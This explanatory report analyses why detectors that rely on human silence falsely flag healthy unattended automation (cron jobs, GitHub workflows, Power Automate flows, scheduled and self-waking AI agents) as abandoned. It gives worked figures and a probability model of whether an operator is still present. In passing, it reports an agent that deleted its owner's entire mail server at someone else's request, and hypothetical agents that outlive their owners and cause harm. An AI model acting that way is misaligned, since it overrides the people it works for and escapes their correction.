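# How unattended automation causes false positives in the detection of abandoned AI agents

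## What separates an unattended system from an abandoned one

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a task by acting on its own. It calls other software, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Like any program on a server, it can keep running after the person who set it up has stopped paying attention, left the company or died. Security teams and researchers want to find such abandoned agents. The most obvious sign of one is a long period without human contact, but a lot of healthy software also runs that way for months or years because its owner wants it to. A detector that relies on human absence will therefore produce many false positives, meaning systems wrongly flagged as abandoned.

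An unattended program and an abandoned one can leave similar logs. Suppose a data job starts at two every morning, copies the day's sales into a database and stops. The analyst who wrote it has not opened it for three years but would object if anyone switched it off. Suppose also that an agent whose owner has died still trades on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by thousands of independent computers, and pays for its own computing from its earnings. Both logs show regular runs, no errors, and no human login, edit or command for a very long time. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about such trading agents, Hu and Fangting (2026) observe that nothing in a blockchain's rules provides a way to distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. Agents ordinarily run while their owners sleep, and Fortune (2026) reported on always-on agents marketed for doing so.

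People want to find the trading agent because nobody looks after it once its owner disappears. According to Hu and Fangting, monitoring ends, so nobody notices if the agent's behaviour drifts, and correction ends, so the drift builds up. There is also no one left to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to cover its server costs, outlives its owner and causes harm years later, when a search for the responsible person finds no one. The paper suggests a remedy borrowed from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. Companies have a more everyday worry, that neglected accounts keep their access rights. IT Brew's *Boo! Beware the ghost admin!* describes highly privileged accounts that remain active without an owner until an intruder finds the credentials.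 None of this is a reason to switch off the sales job, whose owner can be reached by phone.

### Operators, owners and abandonment

An **operator** is the person or organisation that can direct, change or stop a system and is responsible for it. The same party usually has both control and responsibility, but not always. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request and without the owner's knowledge. The paper leaves open whether the owner, the user who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible. A search for abandoned systems has to establish only whether anyone remains who both controls the system and is responsible for it, so it does not need to settle that question.

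An **unattended** system runs without human involvement because its operator intends it to. An **abandoned** system still runs, but nobody directs it, answers for it or intends to return to it. The difference lies in people's intentions and responsibility rather than in what the program does, so the two systems can produce identical logs.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) proposes agents that start working when their owner dies, under a will that lets descendants, a court or a community vote shut them down. Such agents are hard to classify because their owner is dead but intended the whole arrangement. It is reasonable to call one unattended as long as someone with the power to stop it is also accountable for it, and abandoned once no one is.

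**Ownerless** is a narrower, more administrative term than "unattended" or "abandoned". It means that a system has no valid owner on record. Microsoft gives administrators of its 365 software a running count of agents with no assigned owner, while Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) used the word for agents whose creators have left the organisation. These are different tests, since a departing employee may have handed her agent to a colleague. *Control 3.6*, part of a governance framework for Microsoft's agents, treats a missing owner as one of five ways in which accountability can lapse, and calls the whole group "orphaned". Both tests check only the ownership records, so a team may use an ownerless agent every day and maintain it well without having registered an owner.

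Legal writing on autonomous AI also applies the word "abandoned" to systems whose owner nobody can trace. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter, in which software gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and collects the fees. If the record of ownership were lost, the newsletter would carry on as before, but nobody would know whose it was. Fagan describes three ways an AI system could become untraceable: its owner may lose custody of it, another AI system may create it without marking its origin, or its owner may cut the link on purpose to escape tax or liability. An owner who hides to keep the profits is still involved, and may be watching the untraceable agent closely.

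Property law is also slower to infer abandonment than the designers of clean-up tools tend to be. Fagan notes that when a customer leaves a wallet in a restaurant, the law generally requires evidence that the customer intended to abandon it before ownership passes to the restaurant, and that efforts to locate the owner can matter. The customer's absence alone is not enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also distinguishes agents designed to have no accountable principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts) from agents that have outlived or become detached from one. Only the second kind has lost an operator, so agents designed without one are a separate problem.

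### Four separate questions

Much of the confusion about neglected software comes from treating four questions as one: whether the system is active, whether its output is used, whether a human attends to it, and whether anyone is responsible for it.

Activity is the easiest to measure because the machine can report it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a standard for agents that work together, in which each agent sends a "heartbeat" at an interval it has declared, and a server infers from these signals whether the agent is alive. The dead trader's agent could pass that test for as long as its money lasted. In this report, **silence** means the time since the last recorded human action on a system, however busy the system is. Engineers would instead say that an agent has gone silent when its heartbeats stop.

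Use is harder to see, since the user may be another program. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes an agent that updates a customer record that a renewal system reads every Monday. Somebody deletes the agent, and nothing happens until a renewal quote based on the stale record goes out some weeks later. The company was relying on the agent's work even though no person was looking at it. In an interview for IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services firm Concentrix says companies should map who uses an agent, and what its removal would affect, before they retire it.

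A lack of recorded human activity is an imperfect sign that a system is unattended, because only some human actions leave a record. An owner who reads the nightly sales figures and finds them in order has attended to the job without leaving one.

Whether anyone is responsible for a system depends on the people around it. The SC Media column *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* lists four questions a company should ask when an employee leaves: whether she created any agents, whether they still run, whether they should, and whether anyone knows they exist. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

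Vendors distinguish between activity, use and ownership in some places and merge them in others. Microsoft's overview page has separate figures for the hours that agents have run, the people who have used them and the agents without owners. But its list of administrative actions includes assigning a new owner to agents that are "ownerless or active", although an agent can be both. *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021), which announced a Google tool that looks for neglected cloud projects, uses "unattended" and "abandoned" almost interchangeably. The tool itself separates the two cases, recommending cleanup for projects with low usage and reclaiming for projects with high usage but no active owner.

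The answers come apart in familiar ways:

| Case | Example | Active? | Output used? | Does a human attend to it? | Does anyone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy but useless | A nightly job compiles a report that nobody opens any more | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Idle but essential | A "shell" project does nothing except hold a login token that other software needs | Hardly | Yes | No | Yes |
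| Useful but ownerless | An account still runs the late-night backups after its owner has left | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody on record |
| Owned but forgotten | A test environment has outlived its test, and its listed owner has moved to other work | Hardly | No | No | On paper |

Melnyk and Inamov name the shell project as a case that a detector has to distinguish from real neglect, and IT Brew mentions the account that runs backups. The forgotten test environment is a borderline case. It has an operator if its listed owner takes it back when asked, but it is abandoned if she wants nothing more to do with it, even if her name is still in the register.

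The attendance column reads "no" in every row, and it would also read "no" for the sales job and the dead trader's agent. A detector that measures only silence cannot tell these cases apart, because silence reflects attendance, the only column in which they are the same.

### The faulty inference

When nobody directs a system or intends to come back to it, human actions on it stop and the time since the last one grows. But concluding that a system is abandoned because it has been silent for a long time is a mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Intended automation produces the same silence, since an operator has no reason to touch a scheduled job or a data pipeline that works well.

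Silence can be evidence of abandonment, but only to the extent that it is more common among abandoned systems than among systems that still have an operator. Two silent months would be good evidence if people normally edit that kind of agent every week, but almost none if most such systems are jobs that their operators leave alone on purpose.

The difference between calling an agent unattended and calling it abandoned is often a single word. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes dormant agents that keep their credentials, but an agent's inactivity alone cannot establish that anyone has forgotten it. An unused agent with live credentials is a security risk whether or not its owner remembers it. The remedy may differ, however, because an owner who remembers the agent can say whether it is waiting for the end of the quarter.

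*Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners who look for AI systems behind online identities. They treat the lack of an ordinary human footprint as a reason to look closer, not as confirmation. Although they are asking whether an identity is human, the same reasoning applies when asking whether a system has lost its operator. A lack of visible operator activity is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't confirm that the system is abandoned.

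### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can be a simple rule, a trained model or a person with a checklist. Its output is a **flag**, the judgement that a system is probably abandoned. The simplest rule flags a system after a fixed period of silence or low activity, called the **inactivity limit**.

Suppose a company has twenty systems, five abandoned and fifteen with an operator. It flags every system that has had no recorded human activity for more than ninety days. The rule catches three of the abandoned systems: a newsletter whose publisher has died, and two test servers from a project whose team no longer exists. It misses the other two because one lost its owner only three weeks ago and the other has an automatic login that the log records as a person's. The rule also flags three systems that have an operator: a quarterly tax export, a standby server, and a job that compiles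 a report nobody reads.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| With an operator | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

A **false positive** is a flag on a system that still has an operator, and there are three here. Four measures follow from the table:

- The **base rate** is the share of all systems examined that are in fact abandoned: 5 of 20, or 25 per cent.
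- The **detection rate** is the share of abandoned systems that the detector flags: 3 of 5, or 60 per cent.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of systems with an operator that the detector wrongly flags: 3 of 15, or 20 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 3 of 6, or 50 per cent.

In this company, half of the flags are wrong, although the false-positive rate is 20 per cent. That rate divides the three mistakes by the number of systems that have an operator, whereas precision is the share of the six flags that are correct. Precision is the relevant measure for an administrator about to delete a flagged system, and it falls as abandoned systems become rarer.

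In studies of idle machines, a false positive is instead a flag on a machine that somebody or something still needs. If the same six flags are scored this way, the newsletter's flag becomes a mistake because the newsletter still has readers, and the unread report's flag becomes correct because the report serves nobody. Precision stays at 50 per cent, but a different set of flags is correct. A precision figure from a cloud clean-up tool therefore cannot substitute for a figure about lost operators, even when the two are equal.

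## Why working automation can go years without human contact

The three systems that the ninety-day rule wrongly flagged in the example company were all working as intended. The way such automation operates allows a healthy system to run for years without any trace of human contact.

### A scheduled job, step by step

On Linux and similar operating systems, the traditional scheduler is cron, a program that runs permanently in the background. To schedule a job, a person writes one line in a file called a crontab. According to the manual page *crontab(5)*, the line starts with five time fields (minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week) and ends with the command to run. The line for the nightly sales job would begin "0 2 * * *", which means 2:00 a.m. every day. The format has no field for the year, so an entry has no end date. Unless the command contains its own cut-off, the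 job recurs until somebody changes the line or the machine stops.

Once a minute, cron compares every entry with the clock and starts the jobs that are due. It does not check whether the person who wrote an entry has logged in recently.

The job then runs under the account that owns the crontab. This can be an employee's own account, but for work that should outlast any one employee, companies commonly create a **service account**, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The practice is old, and the manual mentions that two software accounts, "uucp" and "news", usually have their own crontabs. The job reads the password or key for the sales database from wherever the operator stored it at the start, so nobody has to type it in.

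Finally, the job has to put its output somewhere. The sales job writes to a database, where another program may pick up the figures. Other jobs add lines to a file. If a job prints anything, cron mails it to the owner of the crontab, unless the entry's author has chosen another address or turned mail off by leaving the address empty. The manual of OpenBSD, another Unix-like system, recommends turning mail off for accounts without a real person's mailbox.

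| Step | Who or what acts | What remains afterwards | Human trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the schedule entry | A person | An edited crontab | Yes |
| cron compares the entry with the clock | cron | Usually nothing | No |
| The job starts and opens the database | The service account, with a stored key | Log lines under the account's name | No |
| The job delivers its output | The job | New rows, a file or a mail | No |
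| Someone repairs the job after a failure | A person | A login and another edit | Yes |

Over three years, the sales job runs 1,095 times, and cron checks its entry against the clock about 1.6 million times. If nothing breaks, the only human action is the edit that scheduled the job.

Logs can also suggest human activity where there is none, or omit a job that is running. If a job in an employee's personal crontab runs at two every morning, the log records it under her name, so a careless reader may conclude that she is working at that hour, even if she left the company last year. Cron also lets root, the administrator account, put a hyphen in front of an entry to stop cron from recording the run in the system log, so a job can run every night without the usual log entry.

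### Scrapers, pipelines and standby servers

A scheduled scraper fetches web pages at set times and extracts data such as a competitor's prices. Like the sales job, it starts on its own, but it depends on a website that somebody else controls. When the site's owner rearranges the pages, the scraper may crash, and its operator has to rewrite part of it. It may also keep running and store empty rows without raising an error, so nobody is alerted that it has stopped being useful. Scrapers therefore tend to need more repairs than jobs that only handle a company's own data. But how often someone edits a scraper depends largely on how often the website changes, so edits are a poor measure of how closely the operator is watching.

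An enterprise pipeline is a chain of jobs in which each program's output is the next one's input. Orders might go from a web shop to a currency converter, then to the accounts, then into a monthly summary. The jobs run under service accounts rather than employees' own, so that the chain keeps running when someone resigns. The servers often have no screen for a person to work at. *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection* (Shen, Young and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for finding cloud servers that do no useful work. It points out that some earlier methods looked for a user at a graphical interface, which most cloud servers don't use. Even when developers change a pipeline, they may leave no trace of human activity on the server, because they often edit the code in a shared repository and let an automatic process install it.

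A disaster-recovery server keeps a copy of an important system, usually in another building, and receives updates from the main server to keep that copy current. If the main server fails, staff or an automatic switch redirect its traffic to the standby. The standby is worth paying for even if that never happens and it never serves a customer. A careful company rehearses the switch from time to time, and that rehearsal may be the only human activity in the standby's records for the year.

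Shen and colleagues use disaster recovery as their typical example of an important application that uses little of a machine's capacity. They also describe the opposite case, common in large companies, where backup, virus-scanning and patching programs keep a server busy although it runs nothing important. Those programs are unattended automation too, and every server may run several.

### Attention by exception

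Leaving working automation alone is sensible. Suppose a company runs 2,000 scheduled jobs and properly checking one takes five minutes. Checking them all daily would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of about twenty people. So operators set up alerts for failures and ignore everything else.

Cron's design suits this habit. By long-standing convention, a Unix command that succeeds prints nothing, so cron has no output to mail. An operator who has received no mail for a year can reasonably assume the jobs are fine.

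Under this arrangement human contact follows failure, which means that the most reliable jobs are the most silent. A simple model shows how strong the effect is. Assume that a job breaks at random, on average λ times a year, and that each breakdown brings one repair and nothing else brings a human to it. The chance that nobody touches the job for *t* years is then e^(−λt). With rates chosen only for illustration, this gives:

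| The job needs a repair, on average | No contact for three months | No contact for a year | No contact for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 5% | Under 0.01% | Practically never |
| Every two years | 88% | 61% | 22% |
| Every ten years | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Real breakdowns can cluster, since one operating-system upgrade can break many jobs on the same day. But whatever the exact breakdown rates, better software runs longer without human contact, so a detector that treats a lack of contact as neglect will tend to flag the operators who built their systems well.

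Abandoned systems that are still running may be no less reliable than maintained ones, so a detector may not be able to identify neglect from the quality of the work. Nobody repairs an abandoned job, so it stops being useful the first time it breaks badly. The abandoned jobs that still work after three years are mostly the ones that didn't need a repair, and their logs resemble those of any other well-built job. A failure is more revealing, because a repair afterwards shows that somebody still takes responsibility for the job.

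Operators who check a job only when it raises an alarm also depend on the alarm reaching someone. If the mail address is empty, or the mail goes to an employee who has left, the job can fail every night while its operator believes it is working. The operator still exists and would want to know about the failures, but hears nothing, just as when the job worked.

### Jobs that are both silent and idle

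Unlike the sales job, which shows activity every day, some legitimate jobs go for months without a run or any human action. A cron job scheduled with "@yearly", for example, starts at midnight on 1 January and doesn't run again until the next 1 January. Such a job might archive the old year's accounts.

Quarterly jobs run at intervals close to a ninety-day limit. If the tax export runs on the first of January, April, July and October, the gaps between its runs are 90, 91, 92 and 92 days in a non-leap year. A rule that flags anything with more than ninety days between runs would not flag the job in the first quarter, but would flag it in each of the other three, a day or two before it was due.

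A short observation period makes this worse. Shen and colleagues fed one of their classifiers six days of data on how busy each server was. A six-day window has about a 7 per cent chance of including a quarterly job's run and less than a 2 per cent chance of including an annual job's. A server that runs only one such job would therefore look idle in nearly every window.

The schedule is more informative than the log here. Someone who reads the crontab in August and finds an entry for 1 January knows why the job hasn't run since then and when it should run next. The entry doesn't prove that anyone still wants the result, since an abandoned annual job has the same entry, but it does show that the lack of runs since January isn't evidence that the job was abandoned.

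### AI agents that run unattended by design

Since 2025, companies and open-source developers have offered AI agents that work on the same principle. OpenAI introduced a feature called Tasks for paying ChatGPT subscribers in January 2025. Fortune (2025) gave the examples of a daily reminder to practise the guitar and a summary of financial news when the markets close. The feature had grown by August 2026, when OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* listed one-time and recurring tasks, monitoring for changes and responses to certain events. OpenAI allows three active tasks on the free plan and up to fifteen on the most expensive plans.

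As with a crontab, people are involved in such a task mostly at the start. OpenAI advises users to run the task once in an ordinary chat, refine the result, and then schedule it. A separate tab lists completed runs and lets the user edit, pause or delete the task. She may have to come back if a step needs her approval or if a linked account, such as her mailbox, is no longer authorised. Otherwise the task can keep running on schedule without her. As of October 2026, the feature was too new for any ChatGPT task to have gone two full years without human contact, which a cron job can easily do.

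Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers three ways to schedule work, which require different amounts of human presence. The simplest repeats a task only while the user keeps a session open. A desktop task needs no open session, but Anthropic says it runs only when the app is open and the computer is awake. A cloud task runs on Anthropic's servers, even when the user's computer is off. According to Anthropic's comparison, a cloud task doesn't stop to ask for permission and can run as often as once an hour. Desktop runs are therefore weak evidence that somebody keeps a particular computer running, and cloud runs don't show even that.

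Anthropic suggests using an agent for a weekly check of technical documentation. The agent reviews recent code changes, finds outdated pages, and proposes corrections for an editor to review. An editor who accepts a correction has attended to the agent's work, but the record of her decision is in the documentation repository. The task's own settings may remain unchanged from the first day.

### Agents that wake themselves

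A fixed task repeats the same instructions. Open-source agent frameworks (kits for building one's own agent) often use a looser arrangement in which a timer wakes the agent and the agent decides whether there is anything to do. OpenClaw calls this a heartbeat. It prompts the agent to work, unlike the Agent Status Protocol's signal of the same name. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as thirty minutes, or an hour with certain kinds of login. At each heartbeat the agent reads a checklist, if there is one, which might include checking for urgent mail or upcoming meetings. If it finds nothing to do, it sends a fixed acknowledgement that the software discards.

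An agent set to wake every half hour does so 17,520 times a year, and its owner may hear nothing. By default, these wake-ups, called heartbeats, send no messages to outside channels, even when the agent finds something. An owner who wants messages has to specify where to send them. A heartbeat that never contacts anyone may therefore reflect a default setting, and it is weak evidence that the owner has disappeared.

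Heartbeats also make edits to an agent's instructions weaker evidence of human contact. For a cron job, those edits are the one reliable trace of a person. But an OpenClaw owner can ask the agent to rewrite its own checklist, or to do so whenever the list becomes stale, so a recent change to the file may be the agent's work. OpenClaw does separate heartbeats from real messages when it checks whether a conversation has gone idle, and it measures idle time from the last real message.

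Some agents also receive automatic messages where a person's messages would normally go. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were meant to run on their own for tens of hours, but the language model kept writing that it had finished. Each time, the experiment's software replied "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." It also restarted the agent every hour with a new opening message. A transcript of such a run contains many apparent user messages, even though no user needs to be present.

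Other designs separate the agent's working session from the user's connection to it. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a daemon holds the session, so the agent can keep working after the user disconnects. The daemon also carries messages between agents, and a message can wait in a queue until its recipient is active again. One agent can therefore give another more work after the user has gone.

Agents also spend a lot of time waiting, like the standby server, but for shorter periods. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses 35,037 sessions of coding agents in everyday use. The median session was executing something for only 20 per cent of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted one to ten minutes, but some lasted hours, including overnight, while the agent waited for an approval, a further instruction or the result of another agent's work. The study recommends that software record "waiting"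 as a separate state from "running" and "finished" and, where possible, note what the session is waiting for. This record would explain an agent's inactivity, as the crontab entry does for an annual job. The figures describe sessions in active use, so they don't show how long a healthy agent can go without contact from its operator.

### When absence starts the work

In all these cases the agent works whether or not its owner is there. Some agents use the owner's absence as the signal to start. The maker of Kōan, an open-source agent, advertises that it "works while you sleep" and uses up the idle part of a Claude subscription on code reviews and bug fixes.

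Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of twelve open-source agent projects, without running them, to see what each does while its user is away. The assistants mainly use the absence as a convenient time for background work. Sentient, for example, waits until the user is idle to remove duplicates and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about them. The companions, which their makers present as friends or partners, vary more in how they handle absence. The add-on dylan-heartbeat wakes the model after a set period of silence to decide whether to write to the user, and sends whatever the model produces unless the model explicitly declines. Another project, pulse, saves a short note about the interval even when the model has chosen to rest.

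A cron job set for two in the morning runs whether or not its owner has been in touch. In the design Feng and colleagues found in dylan-heartbeat, the owner's silence causes the activity, so a longer absence can produce more of it. A stream of messages and diary entries from such an agent is therefore not evidence that its owner is involved. It isn't evidence that the owner has gone for good either, since the owner may have been away for only an afternoon.

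GenericAgent, an open-source agent that operates its user's own computer, can do a lot of work after its user has been away only briefly. A small script checks at intervals whether some condition holds and, if it does, gives the agent a task. In one overnight session, the condition was that the user had been away for more than thirty minutes. Without a specific assignment, the agent spent roughly fifteen rounds examining the computer's network connections, writing three small monitoring tools, summarising what it found on technology sites, and correcting an inconsistency in the names of its own files. The user had prohibited payments, external publishing and destructive changes to the system beforehand.

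During that session the agent also counted 267 scheduled tasks and 86 services set to start on the computer without a human command.

The session fully qualified as unattended operation because the user had chosen both the trigger and the limits. But a user who has died also meets the thirty-minute condition, as a sleeping user does, and will keep meeting it. With the same trigger, the agent could keep finding itself work for as long as the computer stayed on and the language model remained available.

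## Inactivity limits and what a period of silence shows

Companies that host other people's automation pay for the machines it runs on, so they have a reason to stop jobs that nobody wants any more. Several use an inactivity limit to find those jobs. GitHub has one of the simplest limits, and its users have argued about it for years.

### GitHub's sixty-day rule

GitHub stores each project in a repository, which holds the project's files and a history of recorded changes, called commits. GitHub also runs jobs, called workflows, on its own computers. Some workflows start when a programmer changes the code, and others run on a schedule written in the same five time fields as a crontab entry.

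To prevent unnecessary runs, GitHub disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without repository activity, according to its *Disabling and enabling a workflow*. GitHub deletes nothing, and the owner can turn the workflow back on with a button or a command.

The 60 days run from the last change to the repository. GitHub doesn't define "activity" more closely, but its users generally take it to mean commits. The job's own runs don't count, so a workflow that has succeeded every night for two months can still lose its schedule. The rule therefore measures silence fairly directly, but not whether anybody still wants the job. In a question headed *Prevent scheduled GitHub Actions from becoming disabled*, a maintainer of several packages for the Julia programming language described nightly tests on code that other people use but that sometimes goes months without maintenance.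 Nightly tests are especially useful in those months, because a failed test may be the maintainer's first sign that an update elsewhere has broken the code.

The rule can also miss jobs that nobody wants, because any commit to a repository restarts the 60 days for every job in it. If ten programmers commit to a repository every day, a workflow that a former colleague set up there can go on compiling a report that nobody reads.

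### The diabetes apps

Loop is an open-source app that people with diabetes use to support their treatment. Each user makes a personal copy of the code on GitHub (a "fork"), has GitHub build the app, and installs it through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing test versions. TestFlight builds expire after 90 days, so a scheduled workflow checks for new releases every week and rebuilds the app once a month, even if the code hasn't changed.

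LoopKit's documentation page *Automatic Update & Build* explains "inactive" as "stable code", meaning no new commit within 60 days. For an app that supports medical treatment, two months without a commit may mean that nothing needed fixing. If GitHub then disables the workflow, the user gets no new build and no warning e-mail. The log shows a green tick beside a very short run that skipped the build, so an operator who relies on failure alerts would see nothing wrong.

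LoopKit therefore tells users to set a monthly reminder, check TestFlight for a new build, and re-enable the workflow by hand if there isn't one, even though the job was meant to make monthly attention unnecessary. TestFlight starts sending warnings when fewer than 20 days remain, so a user who forgets the reminder can still act before the app stops opening.

Some of the trouble with Loop has another cause. In *Scheduled action in fork keeps getting disabled*, a maintainer, marionbarker, reported that GitHub kept disabling the Loop build although the original repository had recent commits. Builds in forks of similar diabetes apps in the same GitHub organisation stayed enabled. LoopKit says it doesn't know why, so this case can't count as a false positive of the 60-day rule. One reply suggested a separate monitor to raise an alarm whenever an expected build did not appear. An automated system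 later labelled the discussion dormant because nobody had posted in it for 60 days.

Complaints like these show that false positives happen and that some matter, but they can't show how common false positives are, because people whose unwanted jobs GitHub stopped had no reason to complain.

### Tools that simulate activity

Owners who wanted their jobs to continue soon automated the activity as well. Gautam Krishna R's *Keepalive Workflow* is an add-on that a programmer puts at the end of a scheduled job. When the last commit is 50 days old, the add-on makes a dummy commit, which restarts the 60-day count and lets the job run indefinitely. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*, a catalogue of how open-source projects depend on one another, listed 1,042 repositories that used the add-on in mid-2024. PagoPA's *Keep Alive*, a page in the Italian public payments company's developer documentation, describes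 an action that makes an empty commit under the name "Keepalive".

A careful reader of the history can recognise such commits because, by default, the add-on signs them "gkr-bot" and states their purpose in the message. But users can change both settings. In February 2024 the developer, gautamkrishnar (2024), noted in *Add keepalive using GitHub actions API* that other software could now re-enable a workflow by sending GitHub a command, and the add-on gained an option to do that without a commit. Another script, PhrozenByte's *GitHub Workflow Immortality*, force-enables disabled workflows across all of a user's repositories, so the owner does not have to keep track of each job.

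Users report that GitHub has acted against some attempts to avoid its inactivity limits. LoopKit used to keep its users' forks active with automatic commits to special "alive" branches, but says GitHub disallowed this in April 2025. *How to prevent GitHub from suspending your cronjob based triggers*, a post by Gautam Krishna R on a site for developers, announced an add-on to prevent such suspensions. A user later complained there that GitHub had disabled the add-on. The user planned to force a commit every 45 days instead, "regardless of activity". Gautam Krishna R warned that automated commits may also breach GitHub's terms of service, while another commenter thought that light use would be allowed.

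Keepalive tools, whether or not the terms permit them, make a recent commit weaker evidence that a repository has an operator. In an invented example without these tools, 60 per cent of repositories with an operator have had a commit in the past 60 days, against 2 per cent of abandoned ones. A recent commit is then strong evidence, because it is thirty times as common where there is an operator. If 30 per cent of the owners in each group install a keepalive tool, and some of them later disappear, the shares rise to 72 and 31 per cent, and a recent commit is only 2.3 times as common where there is an operator. A detector that uses only the date of the last commit then has to give less weight to every recent commit, including those by people who don't use a keepalive tool.

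Users mostly install these tools to protect jobs they want, but a tool will keep protecting a job after its owner has died.

The *warn workflow about to be disabled action* handles the same problem without faking anything. It warns the owner that GitHub is about to disable a scheduled job by making the job fail on purpose. If she chooses to renew the job, her decision is evidence that it has an operator. Otherwise, for example if she has died, GitHub disables it.

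### Limits on other platforms

Microsoft's Power Automate lets users automate office work by building "flows", which might save an e-mail attachment or pass a holiday request to a manager. In documentation from April 2025, Microsoft says it e-mails the creator and co-owners of a flow that has had no successful trigger for 90 days. If nobody acts within another 30 days, Microsoft turns the flow off. This limit applies only to flows on free, trial, community and Microsoft 365 plans.

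Microsoft measures the flow's activity, whereas GitHub measures changes to the code. An abandoned flow never reaches Microsoft's limit if it runs every night, but a flow that someone still wants reaches it every year if it runs only annually. If both jobs were in a GitHub repository that nobody edits, GitHub would stop scheduling them. A quarterly flow goes at most 92 days between runs, so its owner may get a warning, but the next run should come well before the 120 days are up.

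An earlier version of Microsoft's limit was stricter. In a thread that Fredrik_Olofsso opened on Microsoft's user forum, people complained about a 60-day limit with seven days' notice, which was too short for a flow that ran quarterly. One user had a flow for reporting broken classroom equipment, which could go several months without a trigger if nothing broke but had to work when something did. Another had flows for reassigning records when an employee left. A third said Microsoft was disabling flows before they had run for the first time.

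A forum expert called the behaviour a bug. Another user later relayed an explanation from Microsoft's product team that the limit was deliberate, because many people tried out a flow and never came back, some flows used capacity without their owners' knowledge, and some had triggers set up so badly that they would never fire. Only the people who never came back resemble lost operators. The product team mainly wanted to save computing capacity, so it did not design the limit to find abandoned agents.

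Power Automate has its own version of the keepalive tool. MoreBeerMorePower's *How to automatically re-enable flow using Power Automate* (2020) explains how to build a flow that reads Microsoft's shut-off e-mail, identifies the flow it concerns, and turns that flow back on. Microsoft sends the e-mail so that a person will make a decision, but with this flow nobody needs to read it.

Two other limits are milder. GitHub's *Announcing the Stale Repos Action* introduced a tool for finding neglected repositories within an organisation. By default it waits a year after the last change to a repository's main version, and then it only writes a report for someone to read, so a false positive wastes a few minutes of that person's time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant with new scheduled controls* reports that ChatGPT's scheduled tasks pause automatically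 if the user goes inactive. Because OpenAI's rule depends on the user's activity, a task that keeps running can't hide the user's absence, but the rule can also stop a task that was meant to work while the user is away.

A platform can also give every job an end date, so that it doesn't have to interpret a period of silence. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes recurring tasks that run inside a Claude Code session. According to third-party notes from May 2026, these tasks delete themselves seven days after the user creates them, whether or not the user has been active. A user who wants to keep a task longer has to create it again.

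| Rule | What it measures | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, scheduled workflows in public repositories | Repository activity | 60 days | GitHub disables the schedule |
| GitHub's Stale Repos Action | Changes to the main version of the code | 365 days by default | Somebody receives a report |
| Power Automate, free and Microsoft 365 plans among others | Successful triggers | 90 days, plus 30 days' notice | Microsoft turns the flow off |
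| Claude Code, tasks within a session | Age of the task | 7 days | The task deletes itself |

Some rules are triggered by a person's departure instead of a period of silence. According to Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ*, when the owner of a flow leaves the organisation, Microsoft notifies the flow's owners and turns it off after 14 days if nobody acts. A user explained in *Scheduled actions in an enterprise* that GitHub has a comparable rule for organisations, which stops a schedule when the person who last set it leaves. The user expected to have between one and two thousand repositories and saw no practical way to re-enable their schedules by hand. One resignation could therefore stop hundreds of jobs that the company still wants.

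### The chance that the operator is still there

No single inactivity limit suits every job, but a method from marketing can be used to calculate what a given silence shows about a particular job. *Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987) describes a shop whose customers never announce that they have left for good. The shop has to determine whether a quiet customer has left using only past purchases and the gap since the last one, much as a detector has to determine whether a quiet operator has abandoned an agent.

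The model uses two yearly rates: λ, the rate at which an operator who is still present intervenes, and μ, the constant rate at which she might disappear for good. Earlier, λ counted only random repairs, but here it covers every intervention. The time t, in years, runs from her last recorded action, when she was certainly present. If she has not acted again by time t, either she is still present or she disappeared before intervening again.

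She may still be there and have had no reason to touch the system. This requires that neither an intervention nor a disappearance occurred in t years, which has probability e^(−(λ+μ)t).

Alternatively, she may have disappeared before touching the system again. The chance that she has done either by time t is 1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t), and the chance that the disappearance came first is μ/(λ+μ). Because the silence continues once she has gone, the chance of this history is the product of the two.

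The probability that she is still there is the chance of the history in which she stayed, divided by the sum of the chances of both histories. After some tidying, this becomes:

**P(operator still there after silence t) = 1 / (1 + (μ/(λ+μ)) × (e^((λ+μ)t) − 1))**

The table uses μ = 0.05 as an illustration, meaning that about 5 per cent of operators disappear each year. It shows the chance that the operator is still there, and the last column shows how long the silence has to last before she is as likely to be gone as present.

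| Someone normally touches the system | After 60 days | After 90 days | After one year | After five years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week (λ = 52) | 17% | 0.3% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 7 weeks |
| Every month (λ = 12) | 97% | 93% | 0.1% | Practically 0 | 5½ months |
| Every quarter (λ = 4) | 99% | 98% | 59% | Practically 0 | 13 months |
| Every year (λ = 1) | 99% | 99% | 92% | 10% | 2.9 years |
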